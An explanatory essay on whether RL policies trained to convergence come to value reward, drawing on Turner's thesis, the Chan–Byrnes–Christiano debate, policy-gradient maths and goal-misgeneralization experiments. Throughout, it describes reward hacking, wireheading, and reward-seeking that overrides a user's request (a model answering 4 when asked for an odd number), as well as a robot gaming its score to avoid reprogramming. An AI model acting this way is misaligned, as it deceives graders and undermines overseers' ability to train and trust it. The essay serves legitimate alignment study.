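# Whether training to convergence produces policies that value reward, and why convergence is doubtful in practice

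## What it means to converge and what it means to value reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of large language models. Training makes systems better at earning reward, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether it also makes them care about reward, so that a capable enough system would pursue a high score even when that meant doing the intended task badly.

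One side argues that training would produce a policy that values reward if it ran to its limit, or "converged". A common reply is that real training never gets that far. But people use both "converge" and "value reward" in several senses, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

Suppose engineers want a robot to clear trash from an office. A supervisor presses a button whenever a piece of trash lands in the bin, and each press sends a reward of 1 to the computer that runs the training. The neural network that controls the robot uses what the cameras show to assign a probability to each possible next movement, and the robot picks a movement according to those probabilities. This rule from situations to probabilities is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.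 An *episode* is one complete attempt, say ten minutes in one room. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, so getting three wrappers into the bin gives a return of 3.

Returns vary with luck, so training aims at their average. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a primer for newcomers, defines this expected return as

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is one possible course of an episode, $R(\tau)$ is its return, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every course the policy and its surroundings might produce, weighted by probability. A robot that bins three wrappers in half of its episodes and one in the other half has an expected return of 2.

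The average also depends on where episodes start. The situations that occur in training, and how often each occurs, make up the *training distribution*. If the button stays in the supervisor's hand in every training room, then $J$ doesn't depend on what the robot would do if the button were on the floor. Two policies could do opposite things in that situation and have the same expected return.

Language models fit the same scheme. In the set-up of *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the prompt is the starting situation, each token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action, and the situation after each action is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit, and a verifier gives a reward for the whole response only at that point. The verifier in *Composition-RL* (2026) gives 1 if the response matches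 the known correct answer and 0 if it does not, so the expected return on a maths problem is the probability that the model solves it. Prompts take the place of the robot's rooms, and *Poly-EPO* (2026) treats them as draws from a training distribution. Whatever does the scoring is called a *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, like the supervisor with the button.

Reward goes to the training process, which uses it to adjust the policy's parameters. The policy itself need not receive it. A robot may have no sensor for reward, and a language model has finished its answer before the verifier produces a score. Common usage in the field blurs this distinction. OpenAI notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence is fair shorthand for what training does to the policy, but as a description of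 the trained network's goals, it assumes that the network values reward, which is the question in dispute.

### When training has converged

In the weakest sense, training has converged when the parameters stop changing. Each update is an estimated direction multiplied by a step size, so engineers can make any policy, good or bad, converge in this sense by shrinking the step size fast enough.

A more interesting condition is that the *expected update* is zero, meaning that the parameter updates cancel out or vanish when averaged over everything the policy might do. Parameters with this property form a *stationary point*. Suppose a robot's policy gives probability zero to reaching for anything on the floor. No trash ever gets to the bin, so every episode returns 0, the worst possible return. The expected update is still zero because training has no successful attempt to build on.

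*Convergence to an optimum* is a much stronger condition. It means training has settled on a policy whose expected return no available policy could beat. The expected update is normally zero at an optimum too, because otherwise a small change in the parameters could still raise the return. But a zero expected update doesn't imply an optimum, as the robot that never reaches for trash shows. Even optimality doesn't fully determine behavior. OpenAI points out that several actions can tie for the highest expected return, and an optimal policy may then choose any of them. The policy is also optimal for the training distribution, which doesn't directly tell us how it would act in the room with the button on the floor.

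In practice, training estimates the expected update from a limited number of attempts. *Composition-RL* describes how this works in Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. When the responses are all wrong or all right, the comparison shows no difference in correctness, and the prompt contributes no update. If a model solves a problem one time in a hundred and training samples eight responses, all eight will be wrong about 92% of the time. On most passes, then, the problem doesn't change the parameters, although the success rate could in principle rise a hundredfold. A missing update can therefore mean either that the model has mastered a problem or that it hardly ever solves it.

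People arguing about convergence often switch between these conditions. The claim that a fully trained policy would value reward assumes that the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more reward. A flat reward curve doesn't establish this, because a poor stationary point or a tiny step size would also flatten the curve. Sceptics' replies concern different conditions too. The reply that the update vanishes before the policy learns to value reward is about stationary points, while the reply that developers stop the run early is about parameters that would have kept changing. Someone could accept both replies and still believe that an optimal policy would value reward. But even a proof about optimal policies could leave us knowing little about the models that companies release.

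### What valuing reward could mean

"This system optimizes reward" sometimes means only that the system scores highly, which it could do with almost any motive, or with none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, so it reliably collected reward without seeking either the coin or the reward.

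Højmark and colleagues study *reward-seeking*, which they define as representing the grader and letting beliefs about what it rewards guide behaviour. In one example, they asked a late training checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training) for a random odd number, and included in its input a seemingly stray block of data revealing that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, ignored the request and answered 4. This counts as reward-seeking because the model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour. A reward-seeker may want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and they deliberately count both.

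They also distinguish reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which is earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. A coding model might pick up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" and earn undeserved reward without ever reasoning about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker that expects honest work to score best will do honest work. Reward hacking is therefore some evidence of reward-seeking, but not proof.

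In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) uses a different test. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns plenty of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it might choose between getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any, and eating the pizza without getting the reward. For the robot, the choice is between having the button pressed while the trash is still on the floor, and having a clean floor with the button disconnected. The robot never faces this choice in ordinary training if the supervisor presses the button when, and only when, trash lands in the bin.

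Robots with identical scores in the office could differ on all of this. One might have good habits of spotting and grabbing trash, and keep filling the bin after the button broke. Another might do whatever it believes the supervisor will reward, because the supervisor reprograms robots that score badly. It would stack chairs if it came to believe that the supervisor now rewards that. A third might take the button from the supervisor and hold it down in a filthy room. This is *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by interfering with the process that computes or stores it.

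Turner's thesis is about agents that value reward intrinsically, above other things, but his test measures only choices. The chair-stacking robot would pass because it scores well to avoid being reprogrammed, so it would choose the button over the clean floor for as long as the score protected it. To identify agents that value reward intrinsically, an experimenter would have to offer reward that doesn't help the agent get anything else it values. An experiment can therefore find strong reward-seeking without refuting Turner's thesis.

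### Turner's thesis and the exchange of 2022

Turner argues from what reward does mechanically. When the robot puts a wrapper in the bin, reward triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led to that result, such as recognising the wrapper and steering the arm. Turner describes reward as chiselling habits of thought into the network, and proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. Suppose the robot learns, correctly, that pressing the button causes an update. On this account it still has no reason to press it, because its past updates strengthened computations about trash, not about obtaining updates. If it can look ahead, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away. Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning "will not come to intrinsically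 and primarily value their reward signal".

Turner acknowledged that whether an agent comes to value reward depends on which computations are active when the reward arrives. If an agent is already acting on thoughts about reward, the update will strengthen those thoughts, which he described as a path to wireheading. A robot that learns from scratch seems unlikely to have such thoughts early on, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it earns its first reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed that case, and he has since said that it leaves him less sceptical of reward-seeking. He also limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the results of its own actions, and he expected generally intelligent agents to value reward to some degree, as a secondary motive.

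Turner also addressed convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. If those conditions held for people, he argued, your own learning algorithm could force you into addiction, because you would eventually travel to the far side of the world for an extremely rewarding drug. Real agents do not try every action, and an AI that did would soon destroy itself. Turner concluded that the theorems do not apply to real agents, "even in spirit".

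The essay became part of shard theory, a research programme that Turner started with Quintin Pope. The theory describes an agent's values as a collection of "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that particular situations activate. In a critical appraisal of the programme published on 19 December 2022, Lawrence Chan agreed that agents do not always end up pursuing reward. He still expected sophisticated systems to behave much as if they were pursuing it, because training selects for policies that earn more reward.

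In the comments under that post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that programmers do not want reward hacking and will design their training runs so that this selection never finds the global optimum. Chan replied that a much stronger objection would be that algorithms run until convergence have a good chance of "caring" about reward, but that in practice nobody will run them that way. He offered this as a better argument for Byrnes's side without adopting it himself, and explained why he still thought reward hacking was quite likely by default, though far from inevitable.

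Byrnes answered that convergence does not exist in the real world, where there is always something new to discover. He compared this to how he avoids cocaine, never finding out how rewarding it is because he knows it would addict him. Turner endorsed this comment. He said that Chan's version was part of his reasoning, that he had been taking the absence of convergence for granted, and that nothing forces an agent to keep accepting updates from the same reward function. He also suggested that it often makes no sense to talk about the limit, since what happens there may depend on what data the agent would see and whether it could halt its own training.

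Chan claimed that a policy trained to convergence would probably care about reward, but that nobody trains to convergence. Turner's reply supports only the second claim. Elsewhere in the same thread, he disputed the reasoning behind the first, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that has always accompanied reward. His remarks also involve two senses of convergence. He discussed an agent that stops accepting updates, so its parameters no longer change, but he described convergence as overcoming the problem of exploration, which is about finding the best return.

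Settling this question requires knowing what an update strengthens, when it becomes zero, and whether a policy with the highest possible return must value reward in Turner's sense or can merely score well. It also requires knowing the theorems' conditions and how long convergence takes, since a guarantee that takes longer than any feasible run is of little practical use. Byrnes's cocaine example depends on whether an agent can keep its own exploration incomplete. For language models, it also matters how close actual runs come to convergence in any of its senses. A model may start acting on its beliefs about the grader before it is near an optimum. If so, the fact that training stops short of convergence would support Turner's side much less than the exchange assumed.

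## How a policy-gradient update works and when it becomes zero

Turner's picture of reward as a chisel describes the arithmetic of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, estimates that direction from episodes the policy has just played:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

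Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more probable in this situation, and the return $R(\tau)$ sets how far to move in that direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the return as "how good was it?" The expectation averages over episodes the policy generates, so an action the policy never takes contributes nothing, however much reward it would have earned.

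The parameters $\theta$ affect how likely each episode $\tau$ is, but not how much reward $R(\tau)$ it earns, so $\nabla_\theta J$ is the sum of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$ over all episodes, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of $\tau$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns this sum into an average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which training can estimate by sampling episodes. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the starting situation, the policy's choices and the world's responses. Only the terms for the choices depend on $\theta$, so the other terms have zero gradient. Training never differentiates the reward, so a supervisor can supply it by pressing a button. The reward enters the update only as a number that scales the change, so the update gives the network no description of the reward.

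The gradient reaches every parameter to which the action's probability was sensitive. Turner's claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it is a less precise statement of this. The gradient also assigns credit crudely. Many language-model methods multiply the gradient for every token in a response by the same number. If a model writes "the grader probably wants an integer" on its way to a correct answer, the update makes both that remark and the algebra more likely. Over many samples, the changes to the remark's probability cancel out unless making the remark affects the chance of success.

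Most implementations subtract a baseline from the return, ideally the policy's average return in that situation. The difference is called the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update, because raising one action's probability lowers the others', so the baseline's contributions average to zero. With the ideal baseline, an outcome exactly as good as the policy's average has zero advantage and contributes nothing to the update.

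### A robot with three options

Suppose the trash robot faces a single situation and acts once. Its network gives each action $a$ a number $\theta_a$, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

A small increase in $\theta_a$ changes $\log p(a)$ by $1 - p(a)$ times that increase, and changes the log-probability of every other action by $-p(a)$ times it. Putting these into the REINFORCE formula gives

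$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \sum_b p(b)\,r(b)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a)\big) = p(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 when the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on this expression. The push on an action is its probability times its advantage.

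Now suppose a second button is hidden behind a cabinet, and each press gives a reward of 10. The robot already puts trash in the bin 99% of the time and almost never touches this button.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the trash | 1 | 0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.009999 | −0.0099 |
| Press the hidden button | 10 | 0.000001 | +0.000009 |

Every number in the last column is close to zero, even though the expected return is about 0.99 and a robot that always pressed the button would get 10. The button's advantage is about 9, roughly 900 times that of binning, but the robot is so unlikely to press it that this advantage has almost no effect on the update.

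An expected update averages over all episodes, so it can be near zero even when a rare event would have a strong effect, as with the button. Almost no episodes include a press, and the chance of even one in 100,000 episodes is about 10%. But if a press did occur, an update on that single episode with a step size of 0.1 would make pressing the button about six times more probable.

Even if training computed the exact average at every step, the robot would still move away from the button at first, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits and binning's logit rises about a thousand times faster than the button's. Bad actions such as idling also lower the average reward, which makes the favourite action look better than average and strengthens it further. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. By their condition for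 three actions, the button gains on binning only once it is at least one-eighteenth as probable as idling, and it starts at one ten-thousandth. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the button's probability falls for roughly five million steps, to about six in a billion, and the button takes over after about twenty million steps.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the baseline. It also clips the update, so that a batch stops pushing an action's probability up once that probability has risen by a set proportion, commonly 20%, since the policy produced the batch. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this mostly restrains rare actions. An action with probability 0.01 can climb only to 0.012, while the limit for an action at 0.9 is 1.08, which is above any possible probability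 and so has no effect. At 20% per batch, the probability of pressing the hidden button would take about 70 batches, each containing a press, to rise from one in a million to one half.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and uses the mean reward of the group of responses to each prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward. If one robot in a group of eight presses the button and the other seven bin trash, the press gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, whether the reward for pressing the button is 10 or 1,000.

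### Ways for the update to disappear

When there are many situations, each with its own logits, the gradient has one more factor. Up to a constant, Mei and colleagues' formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)} \propto d(s)\; p(a \mid s)\; A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the policy finds itself in situation $s$ and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. The gradient vanishes if any of these factors does.

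The update can harmlessly shrink to almost zero when the policy has mastered the task. If binning really is the best action available and its probability is near 1, the policy's average reward is close to the reward for binning, so binning's advantage is near zero. For rewards of 1 or 0, Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the gradient on a prompt as $J(1-J)$ times a direction that leads from wrong answers towards right ones, where $J$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. That multiplier is 0.25 when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 0.0099 when its success rate is 99% or 1%.

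Advantages also vanish when all the actions the policy is likely to take earn the same reward, whether high or low. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the best action has probability 0.0002 and the other two share the rest about equally, the policy's expected reward is almost a full point below the optimum, yet the gradient's length is at most 0.0003.

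A better action that is never sampled has no effect on the update. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the exact gradient for pressing the button is tiny but not zero. But if every robot in a batch bins trash, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the batch average makes the update exactly zero. Training can also make this problem worse by narrowing the range of responses a policy produces, which is called a loss of coverage.

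Finally, developers may not apply the update. They freeze a model's weights when they release it, and they run test episodes that they never train on. An agent might also influence which of its episodes are used for training. In these cases the gradient could be large if someone computed it.

### Silent groups

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a GRPO group of $G$ responses is all correct or all incorrect, and so gives no update, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is about 92% at a 99% success rate, the same as in the earlier example of a 1% success rate.

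The remaining 8% of groups still produce sizeable updates. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the update on the prompt is the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong responses, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. An even split gives the maximum multiplier of 0.5. A group with seven right answers and one wrong gives 0.33, about two-thirds of that. Without the division by the standard deviation, the same group would give 0.11 against a maximum of 0.25. In a batch of 500 prompts at 99% success, nearly 40 would produce sizeable updates, so learning near 100% success comes in occasional large updates rather than fading smoothly.

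Groups that give no update are common in realistic data too. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no update, as would 17% of groups of 64. When they simulated GRPO on 6,000 one-parameter problems with the same spread of difficulty, the share of such groups rose towards 100% as the simulated policies mastered their problems. *DAPO* reports the same trend in training a 32-billion-parameter model, where the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing. Its method replaces the groups that give no update with new ones.

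A silent group, in which all rewards are equal, can still change the weights if the run uses a KL penalty, as many do. This penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is exactly zero for such a group and only the penalty remains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the update on these problems.

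### Vanishing gradients in language models

The three-action robot is a toy, but Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar result for models that produce text token by token. For a prompt $x$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on the prompt, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own outputs, $L$ is the output length and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient can vanish at any level of performance. PPO obeys the same bound at the start of each round. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the overall update, don't rescue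 the prompt, because its share of the total stays just as small.

Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts where the reward was low and hardly varied. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial $\sigma$ and how much its reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised finetuning, which trains the model to imitate reference answers. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101 on NarrativeQA. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for randomness all gave lower rewards. Supervised finetuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. On some datasets, a shorter finetuning phase using 1% of the labelled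 examples achieved 96% of the full benefit.

Poor exploration could explain these results, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient, as though the model had tried every label at every step. They pretrained networks to spread their probability over certain labels and then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. This matters for Byrnes's point that there is always something new to discover, because the policy may barely respond to a rare action even when the training process has complete information about its reward.

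Follow-up work suggests that these stalls can last. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that as the initial reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to that variance to the power $-1/3$. The gradient can't recover quickly because its rate of change is also small. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with several graders, the initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data. A grader that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores improved the model more slowly than less accurate graders did.

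Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how policies get stuck. In simulations with exact gradients, they gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre output started out more probable than the best one, the policy concentrated on it and stalled, and it stalled for longer the rarer the best output was. When they cut the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They saw a related effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints. Giving it half the reward for satisfying one constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one, in cases where rewarding it only for satisfying both taught it both.

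Binning trash is the robot's mediocre output. Shang and colleagues also proved, for a simple class of softmax policies, that changing the rewards of sufficiently improbable outputs barely changes the policy over a given stretch of training. With exact gradients, two robots would keep nearly identical policies for millions of steps even if the hidden button gave one a reward of 10 and the other no reward.

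### What a vanished update does to values

An update of zero changes no parameters, so it cannot give a policy a desire for reward or remove one. Suppose two robots now bin trash every time, one from habit and the other because it believes the supervisor rewards binning. Since each robot's reward no longer varies, its advantages are zero and it keeps the motive it already has. Those motives came from earlier updates, when the robots still failed often enough for their rewards to vary. A language model's motives may also come from pretraining.

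The formula for the gradient shows when the update vanishes, but not whether the policy has learned to value reward by then. Anyone who argues that it hasn't needs separate support for that claim. Similarly, someone who thinks training would eventually instil a desire for reward can't appeal to more episodes at 100% success, because those episodes produce no update.

The hidden-button example also assumes that the robot starts out indifferent to reward. The robot has a one-in-a-million probability of pressing the button because it only finds it by accident. A robot that already wanted reward, and worked out from a manual what the button does, would have a high probability of pressing it from the start, and the first update would strengthen the reasoning that led it there. So the example shows that training is slow to teach an indifferent robot about the button, but it can't show that robots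 start out indifferent. That assumption is doubtful for language models, given their pretraining.

In practice, parameters often keep moving when the expected update is zero. Individual samples still produce updates in different directions, training on other prompts changes parameters that also affect this one, and a KL penalty may pull the policy towards the reference model. If this movement makes the robot drop wrappers, rewards vary again and further updates correct the behaviour. A change only in why the robot bins trash leaves the reward the same, so the updates don't correct it. By this reasoning, training preserves successful behaviour much better than it preserves or suppresses any particular motive behind it. A KL penalty is a partial exception, since it discourages a model from reasoning about its grader on training prompts if the reference model rarely did so.

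Situations that never occur in training have $d(s) = 0$, so training never uses reward to correct what the policy does in them. Suppose the finished robot, with its weights frozen, finds the supervisor's button on the floor of a customer's office. If it has no interest in the button, pressing it by accident won't create one, because the press triggers no update. If it wants reward, it can hold the button down all day, and nothing will train the habit out unless someone collects the episode and resumes training. Its first response to the button depends on how its training on wrappers and bins generalises, because the parameters updated in the training rooms also produce its behaviour in the office.

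## Whether a policy with maximal training reward must value reward

Suppose that training does reach an optimum, leaving aside how often this happens. Except where several actions are equally good, this determines how the policy behaves on the training distribution, but not why. If a motive other than valuing reward could produce the same behaviour in those situations, an optimal policy need not value reward.

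### Three robots with the same score

Suppose each episode contains one piece of trash. The supervisor watches the bin through a camera and presses the button once if trash drops into view. One robot values binned trash. Another values reward in Turner's sense and knows how the supervisor decides when to press. A third has no overall aim, only habits, such as reaching for any wrapper it sees and carrying any wrapper it holds to the bin. If the camera always points at the bin, all three robots bin the trash every time and have an expected return of 1.00, so they can't be ranked by reward.

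Now suppose that in 2% of episodes someone has knocked the camera askew, so it shows the gap behind a cabinet, and the supervisor mistakes this gap for the bin. The robots can see where the camera points. In these episodes, hiding trash behind the cabinet earns a reward of 1 and putting it in the bin earns 0.

| Robot | Camera always works | Camera askew in 2% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Values binned trash | 1.00 | 0.98 |
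| Values reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has habits of binning trash | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Has the same habits, but hides trash when the camera is askew | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because of the grader's error, a robot that simply values binned trash doesn't get the maximal reward. With one extra habit, it would score as high as the robot that values reward, so a policy can be optimal without valuing reward.

With the askew camera, the robot faces the choice in Turner's test, between reward without the task and the task without reward, and every optimal policy takes the reward. But Turner's definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably. The robot with the extra habit might ignore a button lying on the floor, because none of its habits involve buttons. However, *Reward is not the optimization target* allows that an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward explicitly, and an agent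 with enough habits for getting undeserved reward would pass the test. So part of the disagreement is about how far such habits extend beyond the cases in which the agent learned them.

### The case for expecting a reward-valuing policy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that ties in reward are not typical. If a system understands the world well, he wrote, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. The rewards differ because graders make mistakes, which Christiano thought developers would need to take extraordinary pains to prevent. He therefore expects gradient descent to select for reward-based policies over time. He granted that this isn't a theorem, but he considers lower loss (here, higher reward) a strong reason to expect training to find one policy rather than another.

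The argument gets stronger when the grader makes many different mistakes. Suppose the 2% consists of 50 kinds of error, each affecting 0.04% of episodes. The robot with habits then needs 50 extra habits. Lacking any one of them lowers its expected return by only 0.0004, and the robot learns each habit slowly because the update for a situation scales with how often that situation occurs. The reward-valuing robot needs only its one aim and an understanding of how the supervisor works, and it could exploit a new kind of error the first time it encountered one. A robot with all 50 habits would still earn as much reward in training, but that policy looks harder to find.

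Christiano also acknowledged that a complex mix of heuristics might be faster or simpler than explicitly pursuing reward. A robot that stops to think about the supervisor before picking up each wrapper uses more time and computation than one that acts by reflex. If episodes are short or the network is small, the reflexive robot may get more reward.

Lawrence Chan expects training on a broad range of tasks to select for agents that pursue a representation of reward itself, and against agents that pursue imperfect correlates of it. Many things correlate perfectly with reward when a robot is trained only to clean offices, but far fewer do so in every task if developers also train the same system on mazes, poetry and programming. Chan's intuition comes partly from research on robust classifiers, where retraining on rebalanced data is often enough to stop a model relying on a misleading feature.

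Turner had conceded something similar in his essay. He wrote that with a broad curriculum, many tasks might all reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforces its own specialised thinking only in its own context. But he added that such a curriculum selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

Training on a broad range of tasks eliminates narrow goals such as binning trash, since a policy that wants only that will do badly at tasks like writing poems. It doesn't eliminate a bundle with one goal for each task, though it favors a single general goal over a long list of narrow ones. Reward isn't the only general goal. A policy that wants to follow its instructions could also cover every task, and it would tie with a reward-valuing policy wherever the grader scored instruction-following accurately. So Chan's argument, like Christiano's, depends heavily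 on grader errors to give reward an edge over other general goals.

### Selection for whatever accompanies reward

Turner's main reply is that training doesn't select for reward alone. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. Turner also considers the question of why an early agent wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He answers that if the room is blue, we could equally ask why the agent doesn't think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue.

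This reply is correct when the camera works. When the camera is askew, binned trash no longer always accompanies reward, but trash falling into the camera's view still does, so a robot that wants trash on camera remains optimal. If the supervisor also sometimes dozes off and leans on the button, trash on camera no longer always accompanies reward either, but a robot that wants the button pressed is still optimal. Each new kind of error rules out some correlates of reward, and those that remain tend to be closer to the machinery that produces it. Turner can always find another alternative to reward, but a robot that wants the button pressed may be nearly as dangerous as one that wants reward, so the distinction matters much less in practice when the grader is bad enough.

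Turner also uses evolution to argue that selecting for something doesn't guarantee agents that pursue it. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly and through relatives. Yet it produced people who care about food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. Christiano replies that human minds are suboptimal for genetic fitness in many ways, that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen that desire.

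Christiano's reply seems right if we assume training converges. Evolution had not finished adapting humans to contraception, so humans are an example of selection that stopped well short of an optimum. The example still refutes the simple inference from "we selected for X" to "we got an agent that pursues X", which is all Turner claimed.

In his exchange with Chan, Turner compared selection arguments to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not biology. The gunsmith notices that wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage and concludes that wolves will evolve them, but no series of mutations leads there. This is an objection to predicting what training finds from what would score best, so it leaves open what the best-scoring policies are like. In the same exchange, Turner gave a probability of about 2–5% that agents end up deciding primarily on the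 basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about 60% that they value reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

### What agents pursued when correlates came apart

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built games where the source of reward had an obvious correlate, then separated the two. They trained networks from scratch with PPO, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, the only source of reward was a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

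They then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it favoured moving right. PPO's second network, which predicts returns, had learned a different correlate of reward, even though it shared most of its layers with the policy and learned from the same rewards. It gave high values to being near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

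An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude baseline that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

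Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the last chests, although half were useless.

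These agents earned high training reward while pursuing something else, so high reward is compatible with goals other than reward. But the experiments don't cleanly rule out reward-seeking. An agent that wanted reward but had only seen coins at the right-hand end wouldn't know whether the coin or the location produced the reward, so it might also run past a coin placed elsewhere. The better reason to doubt that these agents wanted reward is that small networks trained from scratch on video games probably had no concept of it.

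When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that only runs right gets about half of the randomly placed coins by accident, as the baseline did, it loses only about 1% of the available reward. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere. In the maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

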